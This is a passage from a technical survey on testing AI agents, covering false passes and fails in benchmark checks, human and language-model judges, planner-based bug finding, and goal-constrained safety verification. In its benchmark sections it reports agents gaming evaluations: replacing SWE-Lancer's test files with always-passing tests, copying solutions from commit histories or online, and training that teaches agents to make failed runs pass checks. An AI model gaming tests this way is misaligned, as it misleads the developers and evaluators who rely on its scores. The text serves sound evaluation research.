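To measure a and b, testers need a more trustworthy verdict than the check's on a random sample of runs, including runs that failed the check. Let p be the share of passing runs the reviewers judge good, and f the share of failing runs they judge good. Then s = qp + (1 − q)f, from which a = q(1 − p)/(1 − s) and b = (1 − q)f/s. In the robot's case, only 16 of the 600 failing runs are good, so a sample of 100 failing runs would probably contain two or three good ones, which is too few to estimate b well. Reviewing only the passing runs takes less work and is more common, but it cannot reveal any false fails.

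### What benchmark audits have found

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven also had faults in the tasks themselves, so that an agent could succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it.

The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the check passes an agent that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

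Other checks accepted evidence of success that an agent could produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. For one kind of attack, its check searched the database log for a SLEEP command, which an agent could place in a query without the database executing it. This flaw inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. A similarly flawed check for the robot would look for a "close door" command in the robot's log without confirming that the door moved.

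False fails can distort scores just as much. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 problems in its Chrome section, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

Hidden unit tests have had the most scrutiny, largely because of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that developers had reported in open-source Python projects. Each comes with tests from the original human repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

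- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct repair did not need. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had not requested. One description set out a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
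- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard. But 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for much of the remaining 19.1%. Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

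OpenAI's selection could reveal many false fails but few false passes, because false passes would mostly be among the problems that models seemed to solve. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that examined those problems and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct repair.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both figures may be too low, because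 neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

This time the audit did look for false passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests cover too little of the requested feature. The figure from the agents' review was only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

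### Comparing tests with human review

Maintainers expect more of a contribution than passing the project's tests. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

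The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because 11 of those 15 had already failed the tests and only the other four could be false passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a fault in its main function. One of the four passes was therefore false if success means that the main function works, but all four were false if it means that the maintainers could merge the code as it stands. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, compared with 1.3 hours for the original maintainer to do a whole task from scratch.

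METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger repeat that used actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 proposed changes written by five models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. Reviewers disagree with each other and with their predecessors, so human verdicts need correcting too.

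METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. This is the correction formula with a = 0 and b = 32%, so it assumes the maintainers never accept bad work and reject good work from models and humans equally often. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test pass rate, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but rejected others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

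The maintainers also looked at a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one of these problems. METR calls this a false-negative rate of 3.7%, though in the notation above it is closer to f than to b. One in 27 is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. The result also need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which deliberately focused on problems that a strong model kept failing.

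METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The study is better evidence for having reviewers judge both passes and fails without knowing the author, and for including known good work to see how often they reject it.

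### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can read a long transcript far more cheaply than a maintainer can and apply an informal standard such as "properly". But its error rates are unknown until someone measures them. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a language-model judge without any evidence of its accuracy or consistency. On tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", the judge accepted an empty reply. This error and a fault in the benchmark's text matching together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

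Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who tested language models against hidden PDDL models, made a more direct comparison. In one set-up, a second call to the same language model reviewed each action before the agent took it. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state. On solvable tasks, inapplicable actions ended 66% of runs with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer mainly made runs longer, and 15% of them exhausted their budget of tool calls, compared with 0.6% without it. It therefore missed most of the errors that a simple program detects with certainty. This may be partly because it had only the agent's information, and a stronger model with access to the state could do much better.

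Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy, its agreement with people and its consistency when it sees the same case twice. They also recommend designing it to resist text written to persuade it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning problems from science, follows part of this advice. Fixed code calculates an exact score on data that the agent cannot reach. A separate auditing agent acts as the judge and supplements that score by reading each run for signs of cheating. The researchers had compared this auditing agent with human judgement.

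### Why the error rates change under training

If developers train the robot's agent to pass the check, they reward false passes as well as real ones. The agent may therefore learn both to succeed more often and to make failed runs pass the check.

Suppose that before training, the check passes 15% of bad runs (a) and fails 5% of good ones (b). After training, 400 of 1,000 runs are good, and the check passes 380 of them. It also passes 360 of the 600 bad runs, so a has risen to 60%. The observed pass rate is (380 + 360)/1,000 = 74%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.74 − 0.15)/0.80, which is also about 74%, but the true success rate is 40%. The tester needs a new sample of human verdicts on the trained agent, none of which were used in training.

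Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without doing any of them. The test files were in a password-protected archive, but the agent didn't need the password to replace them with tests that always pass. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. METR also suggested that training on automatically scored tasks could widen the gap between scores and usefulness, but it could not test this because it studied only one model.

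The false-fail rate, b, can also change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the problem description did not clearly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of the software being repaired. A model that has seen the answer can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs, so b is lower for that model. Its score rises even though it is no better at repairing unfamiliar code.

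### Testing agents against hidden formal models

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by checking every run against a hidden PDDL model of the task.

One of their tasks asks the agent to move all traffic in a region onto one server and "decommission the other server safely". In the hidden model, three batches of traffic must end up on the first server, which must be on, and the second server must be off. "Safely" became a precondition that the agent can switch off a server only when no traffic is assigned to it. The shortest plan takes four actions to move one batch to the first server, assign a waiting batch there, and then switch off the second server. An agent that starts by trying to switch off the second server fails at once.

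The tasks come from five domains, and their shortest plans range from two to 63 actions. Three domains are standard planning problems, but the team replaced their object names with random strings so that models could not simply recall published plans. The other two, server management and hospital beds, are new. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from the PDDL files, and the team checked them by hand.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all well behind the frontier of late 2026. It ran each of the four models on all 50 tasks, using six ways of prompting for a complete plan ("offline") and three designs for an agent that acts through tools ("online"). This produced 1,800 episodes, 1,200 offline and 600 online.

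| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 78% | 40% |
| 95% interval for that result | 65–90% | 25–55% |
| Failures due to an inapplicable action | 89% | 84% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised, all episodes | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

GPT-4o scored best offline when asked to reason step by step before writing the plan, which raised its success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%. With only 40 tasks, however, a gain had to reach 25 percentage points to remain statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, and no gain was that large. Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that samples and scores many partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate for three of the four models.

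The ten unsolvable tasks tested whether the models could recognise that no plan existed, which success rates usually hide. In one, the team had removed the only truck in the destination city. Across both regimes, the models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of the 22 offline successes came from a single task. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. Unlike in τ-bench, doing nothing earned no credit, because the agent had to declare the task unsolvable. The study also reports solvable and unsolvable tasks separately, so an agent that declared every task unsolvable would score 100% on the unsolvable tasks and zero on the solvable ones.

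With a formal model, the team could attribute each failure to a cause and know for certain that a task had no solution, without relying on a reviewer's taste. But the benchmark is less realistic as a result, because all five domains keep to the assumptions of classical planning, including that only the agent changes the world. Real agents also fail because they misread a web page or do not know a local rule, and this benchmark cannot measure such failures. Many real systems would also respond to an inapplicable action with an error and let the agent try again, which the team acknowledges would favour the online agents.

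A hidden formal model also does not guarantee that the check matches the request. In the server task, the online agent's instructions describe the goal as having the traffic on servers that run the search service. The formal goal omits the requirement that those servers run the service, and the model allows an agent to stop a service while traffic still depends on it. VAL would therefore accept a plan that carries out the correct four actions and then stops the search service on the remaining server, although an agent would have little reason to do this.

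## Using a planner to judge the agent

A run may fail its success check because the task is impossible rather than because the agent chose its actions badly. For example, a robot without a key cannot deliver a parcel through a locked door. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues knew from their hidden formal models which of their tasks had no solution, but testers who generate thousands of cases automatically usually don't know which ones are impossible.

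A planner can help testers determine whether an agent could have done better. If the planner finds a way to reach the goal from a state where the agent failed, the agent could have succeeded. If it finds a more efficient plan than the agent's, the agent wasted effort.

### When a failure counts as a bug

In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) count a state as a bug only if some other policy would have done better from it. Let V^π(s) be the value that policy π achieves when it starts from state s, and V*(s) the best value that any policy could achieve from there. Then s is a bug in π if

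|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

The value depends on what the tester wants to test:

- **Cost.** The value is the total cost of the policy's actions if it reaches the goal, and infinity if it doesn't. Lower is better. If no plan exists from s, every policy has infinite cost there and s is not a bug.
- **Reaching the goal.** The value is 1 if the policy reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
- **Avoiding failure.** The value is 0 if the run meets a stated failure condition and 1 otherwise.

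Earlier policy-testing methods mostly counted every run that met the failure condition, although MDPFuzz screened its starting states for ones where a good policy could avoid a crash.

Suppose two policies deliver parcel 1 from A to D, starting with the fire door closed. One takes six actions and leaves the door open, and the other takes seven and closes it. Each action costs 1.

| Objective | Best possible value | Policy that leaves the door open | Policy that closes the door |
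|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6 | 6, no bug | 7, bug |
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1, no bug | 1, no bug |
| Not ending with the door open | 1 | 0, bug | 1, no bug |

A planner that minimises plan length returns the six-action plan, so a tester who uses that planner as the reference will report a fault in the robot that the manager wants.

A state can be a bug even if the policy's action in that state is a good one, because the mistake may come later in the run. Steinmetz and colleagues considered defining bugs as individual bad actions instead, but found that a policy can fail without taking a bad action. Suppose the robot is in C with parcel 1, and its policy opens the door whenever it is closed and closes it whenever it is open. Each action belongs to some policy that delivers the parcel, since the robot could go on to D after either one, but this policy keeps opening and closing the door and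 never delivers the parcel.

### Generating states and looking for better plans

Steinmetz and colleagues tested policies from ASNets, neural networks designed so that one policy can handle every problem in a planning domain. Their test procedure has three stages.

1. Build a pool of up to 200 states, beginning with the problem's initial state. To add a state, pick one from the pool at random and take a random walk of up to five actions from it. The walk avoids actions that obviously lead to a dead end, a state from which no plan exists.
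2. Run the policy from each state in the pool and record whether it reaches the goal and at what cost.
3. Search for something better than the policy's run. Any better plan confirms the state as a bug.

The walk can favour actions after which the policy needs many steps to reach the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard domain about stacking blocks, this raised the share of pool states that led to avoidable failures from 8.5% to 64.4%. Like MDPFuzz's crash counts, these figures do not measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use. A second option adds a state only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that is new to the pool. This hardly changed how often the tool found bugs, but the bugs it found were more varied.

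The results show that a plain count of failures can be very misleading. In the Spanner domain, the policy solved all 40 benchmark problems from their initial states. From the states in the pool, it reached the goal in an average of only 2.9 cases out of 142.8, a failure rate of 98%. None of these failures was a bug, because the random walks had led to dead ends. In Floortile and MatchingBlocksworld, which also have dead ends, only 4.6% and 1.1% of the failures were avoidable.

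In Gripper, by contrast, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy reached the goal from every state in the pool, so it had no bugs under the second objective. But for 90.1% of those states, a program for improving plans found a better plan than the policy's.

### Why finding no better plan proves little

Planning researchers have many quick ways to estimate the cost of reaching a goal. Some give an optimistic bound, which is never worse than the true best value, and others give a pessimistic bound, which is never better and usually comes from an actual plan. Steinmetz and colleagues found that such bounds mostly could not confirm bugs without a full search.

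Suppose a policy takes nine actions to deliver parcel 1 from A to D. Finding a seven-action plan proves that the policy used at least two more actions than necessary. In general, a pessimistic bound H(s) confirms a bug if it is better than V^π(s), and the gap between V^π(s) and the optimal value is then at least |V^π(s) − H(s)|. Ignoring the door gives an optimistic bound of five actions: one pick-up, three moves and one put-down. That bound alone does not prove that nine is too many, because the best plan could take anything from five to nine actions.

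If the policy does much worse from s than from a nearby state s₀, while the best possible value hardly changes, then s must be a bug. But Steinmetz and colleagues prove that whenever optimistic and pessimistic bounds confirm a bug by such a comparison, the pessimistic bound for s alone already confirms it. With bounds of this kind, a tester can therefore confirm a bug only by showing that something better than the policy's run exists.

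An optimistic bound can clear a policy, however. If the bound is six and the policy takes six actions, no plan is shorter.

If the search finds no better plan and no bound rules one out, how strongly the result supports the policy depends on how likely the search was to find a better plan if one existed. For the three-parcel robot, a computer can search all 896 states and calculate the best value from each. But people mostly train policies for problems too large for this, and optimal planning was infeasible on most of the benchmarks that Steinmetz and colleagues used.

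The two main search methods often gave different results. Aras is the plan-improvement program that found the lower-cost plans in Gripper, while Lookahead tries every sequence of up to two actions and lets the policy continue from there. In Gripper, Aras confirmed cost bugs in 90.1% of the solved states and Lookahead in 15.2%. In Blocksworld, the figures were 20.1% for Aras and 49.0% for Lookahead. A tester with only one of these tools would have missed most of the provable bugs in one domain or the other.

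Confirming that a failure is a bug is much easier when the agent can undo the effects of every action. A plan then exists from every state, as it does for the delivery robot, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug, and there is no need to search for a plan to confirm it.

### Cheaper ways to confirm a bug

Searching for better plans is slow. Steinmetz and colleagues needed hours to get a meaningful result, partly because each ASNets decision typically took at least a fifth of a second. Later methods make more use of runs the tester has already made.

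Metamorphic testing compares related runs without needing the right answer for either. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies it to pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. If a policy does worse from the easier state, that state counts as a bug. The paper tests the method on three single-agent games, using hand-designed changes that make a state easier, such as making an obstacle simpler to avoid.

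Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, worked out how to derive these relations automatically from a domain model. Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s, and c^π(s) the cost of the policy's run from s. A dominance function D gives a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper state t is than state s:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t).

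If the policy reaches the goal from s, then t is a bug whenever

c^π(s) − c^π(t) < D(s, t).

The policy's run from s is itself a plan, so an optimal plan from s has cost at most c^π(s). An optimal plan from t therefore has cost at most c^π(s) − D(s, t). If the policy's run from t has a higher cost than that, the policy is suboptimal from t.

For example, let s be the usual start of the delivery, with the door closed, and t the same state with the door open. Starting from t saves exactly one action, so D(s, t) can be 1. If the policy takes eight actions from each state, the difference in the number of actions is 0, which is less than 1, so t is a bug. The tester knows that a plan of at most seven actions exists from t without finding the shortest one, which has five.

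The function can also be negative. D(t, s) can be −1, since s is only one action harder than t. If the policy takes five actions from t and nine from s, then s is a bug, because some plan from s takes at most six.

This is consistent with the earlier negative result, because the comparison still gives a pessimistic bound that beats the policy, but obtaining it takes less computation. The program calculates D once in advance for separate groups of variables, then adds up the parts for any two states. The more successful of the two versions that Eisenhut and colleagues built stores the best known cost for every tested state. Whenever a new run improves one of these costs, this version checks whether it can lower the others too, so a late run can expose a bug in a state tested much earlier. Eisenhut and colleagues report that their methods found bugs much more quickly than search did, and that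 combining the two almost always worked best.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with other versions from its own training run. If any version does better from a state, that state is a bug. The method can also switch between versions in the middle of a run. Suppose an early version of the robot's policy carries the parcel straight to C and then opens and closes the door forever, while the final version wanders on the way from A to C but delivers efficiently from C. Following the early version to C and then switching to the final one gives a better plan than using the final version throughout.

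This method alone was competitive with the best existing ones, and combining it with them gave the best results. It will miss a mistake that all the versions make, unless some mixture of the versions avoids it.

Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues propose in *On Picking Good Policies* that developers also use bug searches to choose between policies. A policy with fewer confirmed bugs may be better, or its bugs may just be harder for the available methods to confirm.

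### Safety when outcomes are uncertain

A robot's grip may slip or its brakes may fail, so one action can have several outcomes. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition of a bug to such cases. The tester specifies an unsafety condition, such as driving off the end of a track. A policy is safe from a state if none of its runs from that state can meet the condition. A bug is a state from which some policy is safe but the tested policy is not.

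Jain and colleagues also identify the decision that caused a failure. They define a fault as a decision, made in a safe state, that can lead to a state from which no policy is safe.

One benchmark has a truck on a line of cells. In a simplified version, the truck can change its speed by one unit at each step, and then advances as many cells as its new speed. Suppose it has eight cells left and a speed of three. It could still stop in time by braking, which would take it forward two cells, then one, then none. Instead, it accelerates to four and has four cells left after moving. It then brakes to three, which takes it to one cell from the end. At the next step it brakes to two and runs off the line. The fault is the acceleration two steps earlier, since the truck braked correctly both times after that.

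The tool finds such runs by steering the random outcomes towards the unsafety condition. It then works backwards through each unsafe run and checks whether a safe policy exists from each state. The search accepts an action only if every outcome leads to a safe state or back into a loop that avoids the unsafety condition.

Jain and colleagues took up to 1,000 states from each benchmark problem, and their searches decided almost all of them in a fraction of a second. The searches were this fast partly because a safe policy only has to avoid the unsafety condition and does not have to reach the goal. For example, a delivery robot that never moves is safe by this definition. The search often proved a state safe by finding a loop in which the agent could stay forever. A bug of this kind therefore shows that the danger was avoidable, but not that the agent could have avoided it and still done its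 job.

The tool found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and usually exactly one. Confirming a fault is harder than confirming a bug, because the tester has to prove that no policy is safe after one of the possible outcomes. A search that finds no safe policy proves this, because the algorithm is exact and has ruled out every alternative.

Jain and colleagues also tried limiting the alternatives to those that depart from the tested policy once or twice in a run. This confirmed far fewer bugs and was no faster. A loop that departs from the policy does so again each time it repeats, so it soon exceeds the limit.

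### Agent errors and environment errors

An agent's failure can be caused by its environment, and developers who always blame the agent may spend time retraining it when they should change the environment, for example by moving an obstacle. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes agent errors from environment errors. Differential testing means giving the same input to two independent systems and comparing the results. AIProbe varies the environment and the task, and runs the agent and a search-based planner on each variation in a simulator. It reports an agent error if the planner succeeds where the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner establishes that no safe plan exists.

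One test domain was a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Out of 10,000 generated cases, an average of 6,815 had no safe route. The original agent failed in all of these and in none of the others, so none of its failures were avoidable. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's state, it failed in about 2,138 of the solvable cases.

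The method was much less conclusive for the video game Flappy Bird, which has a far larger state space. With a limit of 30 minutes per case, the planner found a plan for 1,472 of 10,000 cases, classified 817 as impossible and ran out of time on the other 7,711. In the cases that timed out, a failure by the agent could be either kind of error.

Some of the 817 verdicts are also doubtful. The planner tries a limited number of randomly sampled action sequences, so it can fail to solve a task that has a solution. Mehta and colleagues write that a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, then verifies that the task is impossible. But in their comparison, breadth-first search alone found only 20 Flappy Bird cases impossible within the time limit. In the lava domain, by contrast, the two searches produced the same totals.

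AIProbe also requires each action to have a predictable result. When the physics of a simulated walking robot varied slightly between runs, the researchers could count the robot's failures but could not determine what caused them.

### What a reference plan inherits

The planner's six-action plan for the delivery was correct for its goal, which did not mention the door. If the tester adds "the door is closed" to the goal, the shortest plan has seven actions. The robot that closes the door then has no bug in this state, and the one that leaves it open does, although neither robot has changed.

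Errors in the domain model carry over in the same way. In the faulty model where the robot cannot open the door from C, the planner finds no plan if the robot is in C with the door closed and has to fetch parcel 1 from B. A robot that does nothing is therefore not judged to be at fault, although a five-action plan would work in the building: open the door, move to B, pick up the parcel, move back to C and put it down.

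AIProbe's planner tries actions in a simulator instead of reading a written model, which avoids this kind of mistake, but its verdict depends on the simulator. If developers also trained the agent in that simulator, the agent and the planner may both rely on something that is false in the real world, and comparing them will not reveal it.

A test of aircraft collision avoidance shows how much the judgment of an agent can depend on the goal. Mehta and colleagues deliberately damaged the agent's state information, its reward or both, expecting more errors. The original agent made about 263 errors in 10,000 cases, and the damaged ones made between 96 and 125. The researchers found that the damaged agents flew faster and farther, which kept them clear of the other aircraft. They were better agents by a measure that counts collisions, but an airline might judge them worse because of the extra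 speed and distance.

### Agents that act on their history

Steinmetz and colleagues assume that a policy's decision depends only on the current state. They leave versions of ASNets that also use past actions for future work. Eisenhut and colleagues make the same assumption in their metamorphic method. A language-model agent's choices also depend on its history, so V^π(s) does not have a single value for such an agent.

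Part of the method still works when the agent has memory. If actions have predictable results, any sequence that reaches the goal is a plan, whatever the agent remembered when it chose those actions. Its length is an upper bound on the shortest plan's length from the same starting state, so a tester can prove that a particular run wasted actions. But the proof applies only to that run, because the agent may do better or worse when it next reaches the same state by another route.

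Generating test states also becomes harder. A tester can start a policy from any state that a random walk reaches, but a language-model agent also needs a history. The tester can write one, but the agent might never have had that history in practice. The tester can instead let the agent reach the state by itself, but this limits the states that the test can cover.

An agent's history also determines what it knows. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four neural-network agents that look for objects in simulated homes. They changed each task in ways that should not make it quicker, such as sending the agent towards a different object first, replacing one of its actions, narrowing its field of view or changing the lighting. If the agent finished the altered task in fewer steps, they counted its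 original run as non-optimal. This happened in 31.9% of tests on average. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had to visit another place first.

That agent's original route was clearly poor. Some of the other verdicts are harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues explain, a detour can help by letting the agent see more of the home early on. Their definition counts a run as non-optimal if any shorter successful sequence exists, even one the agent had no way of knowing about.

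Suppose the delivery robot is in B with the door open, and parcel 1 is equally likely to be in A or D. The robot can see only the room it is in. If it looks in A first, it reaches the parcel in one move if the parcel is in A and four if it is in D, an average of 2.5. If it looks in D first, it takes five moves if the parcel is in A and two if it is in D, an average of 3.5, so looking in A first is the better strategy. But when the parcel is in D, a planner given the parcel's location would produce a two-move plan, and comparing the robot with that plan would flag its four moves as a bug. The same comparison would flag any strategy in one of the two cases.

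An agent whose behavior varies between attempts could also beat its original run by luck, so testers should rerun the unaltered task to see how often that happens. Wu and colleagues caution that the number of steps is an incomplete measure of quality, and that safety may matter more in fields such as healthcare.

The same problem affects agents that act through tool calls. A planner that knows the full state never has to check it, so its reference plan contains no checks. If the tester compares total calls, every check the agent makes looks like waste. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely checked the state before acting, so penalising checks would discourage something they needed to do more often.

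A fair reference for such an agent is the best strategy that uses the same observations. Computing it means planning over the agent's possible states of knowledge as well as the actual state of the world. When the robot is empty-handed, three parcels can be arranged among the four rooms in 64 ways. If the robot is unsure where they are, the rooms that might hold a given parcel form one of 15 non-empty sets, so there are 15³ = 3,375 states of knowledge. With ten parcels, there are about one million arrangements and about 577 billion states of knowledge.

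## Formal verification: searching for bad plans and proving there are none

A tester can use a planner to look for plans that are better than the agent's or plans that should not exist. Suppose the building's manager requires that the door be open only while the robot is in B or C. This rule is a safety property, a condition that must hold in every state of every run, and a sequence of actions that breaks it is a counterexample. If a search covers every state the robot can reach and finds no counterexample, it proves that the rule holds in the domain model, though not necessarily in the building.

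### Searching for a counterexample

A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests a property in each one. For the delivery robot, it would start with the robot and all three parcels in A and the door closed. It would generate every state one action away, then two actions away, and so on, recording visited states so that it explores each only once.

The rule fails in the 224 of 896 states where the door is open and the robot is in A or D. The six-action plan enters two of these. The robot opens the door in step 3 and moves from C to D in step 5 without closing it, so the rule is broken after step 5 and still broken after the robot puts the parcel down. The seven-action plan, in which the robot closes the door from C before going on, enters none of the 224 states.

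An ordinary planner can do the same job if the tester gives it a violation of the rule as its goal, in this case "the door is open and the robot is in A or D". Any plan it returns is a counterexample. If its search is exhaustive and finds no plan, the rule holds.

Suppose an engineer adds a precondition to the domain model, so that the robot can move from B to A or from C to D only when the door is closed. A new search reaches 672 states, and the rule holds in all of them. The engineer could also prove the rule without listing states. It holds at the start, and only two kinds of action could break it: opening the door, which the robot can do only in B or C, and moving to A or D, which now requires a closed door. This argument works for any number of parcels, while an exhaustive search with ten parcels would have to visit 22,020,096 states.

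### False alarms

In the original model, only 17 states lie within three actions of the start, and one of them breaks the rule. The robot reaches it by moving to B, opening the door and moving back to A. A search that tries short sequences first would therefore report this sequence before the six-action plan. A planner asked to deliver parcel 1 to D would never return it, because it does not deliver the parcel.

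In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that such counterexamples are harmful. An engineer may restrict the domain model to get rid of them, and so block useful plans or introduce new faults. These counterexamples may also distract the engineer from ones that a planner could produce.

One of their examples is a microwave oven with its door open. Starting the oven in this state causes an error, so a model checker that looks for errors returns the one-action sequence "start oven". But if the goal is to heat the food, that sequence is not a plan. The plan that works is to close the door and then start the oven, which causes no error.

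Their other example comes from an earlier project that used the model checker Spin on a planner's domain model. The system had a buffer with room for four blocks of data, two activities that each emptied some of the buffer, and a goal of scheduling five activities that produced data. Spin found a sequence that scheduled both emptying activities first, while the buffer was still empty. Four data-producing activities then filled it, leaving no room for a fifth. Shrinah and Eder point out that a sound planner would never return this sequence because it misses the goal.

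They propose to report a counterexample only if it also reaches the goal. Let p be the safety property and g the goal. In the notation of temporal logic, Fg means that g holds at some point in a run, and Gp means that p holds throughout. The method has three steps:

1. Check that the goal is reachable at all.
2. Add "the goal does not yet hold" to the preconditions of every action, so that nothing can happen after the goal is reached.
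3. Ask the model checker whether every run satisfies ¬(F¬p ∧ Fg).

A run violates this formula if it both breaks the property and reaches the goal. The robot's three-action sequence is therefore no longer a counterexample, but the six-action plan still is. The formula is equivalent to Fg ⇒ Gp, so if the checker finds no violation, every run that reaches the goal obeys the property throughout.

Shrinah and Eder tried the method on a standard planning domain about cave diving, reduced to a single diver. Each swim and each photograph uses up one oxygen tank. The goal is to photograph the first underwater location and return to the surface. The safety property is that the diver always has a full tank in hand or within reach when inside the cave and away from the entrance.

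| What the checker looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Any violation | The diver takes one tank, swims in and has no oxygen left |
| A violation in a run that takes the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and has no oxygen left |
| A violation in a run that takes the photograph and returns to the surface | The diver completes the task, dives again and runs out of oxygen |
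| The same, with the search stopped at the goal | Nothing |

The third row shows why step 2 is necessary. Without it, the checker can add a fatal second dive to the end of a safe plan.

A planner can also do this kind of check. The tester asks it for a plan that reaches the goal but violates the property. Newer versions of PDDL can express the violation as a condition on the whole run. If a complete search finds no such plan, every plan that reaches the goal satisfies the property.

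### What a goal-constrained proof covers

The proof applies to only one initial state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder accept this limit because a planner also works on one task at a time, and they expect many applications to have few enough kinds of goal to check them all. This is easy for the three-parcel robot, where checking all 8,448 single-parcel tasks takes fewer than 7.6 million visits to states. With ten parcels, checking them all would take about 902 million separate searches.

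The method can also make an individual search longer. In one of Shrinah and Eder's experiments, on a model with just over a million states, an ordinary check could stop as soon as it found an error, while theirs had to keep looking for a path from the error to the goal. When there was no error, Spin visited fewer states with the new method because it stopped at the goal, but the planner they used as an alternative visited more once the goal was more than three steps deep.

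Shrinah and Eder also restrict the method to planners that produce no redundant plans. A plan is redundant if it would still reach the goal without some of its actions. Stopping the search at the goal rules out unnecessary actions after the goal is reached, but not before. Suppose the goal is to take parcel 1 from A to B. The robot could move to B, open the door, return to A, pick up the parcel, move to B and put it down. This plan breaks the manager's rule and reaches the goal only at its last step, so the checker can return it. But the first three actions are unnecessary, so the plan is not a valid counterexample by Shrinah and Eder's definition. An engineer using the method would have to check separately for redundant steps.

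When the checker finds no bad plan, however, the restriction is stricter than necessary. The search has covered every run up to the first moment the goal holds, including runs with detours, so the proof holds for any planner whose plans end as soon as they reach the goal.

The proof doesn't cover an agent that may act without reaching the goal. If Fg is false, then Fg ⇒ Gp is true whatever the agent did. A planner that cannot find a complete plan returns nothing, and the robot stays where it is. But a policy or a language-model agent acts before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If it moves to B, opens the door, returns to A and then gives up, it has left the fire door open, but Fg ⇒ Gp still holds.

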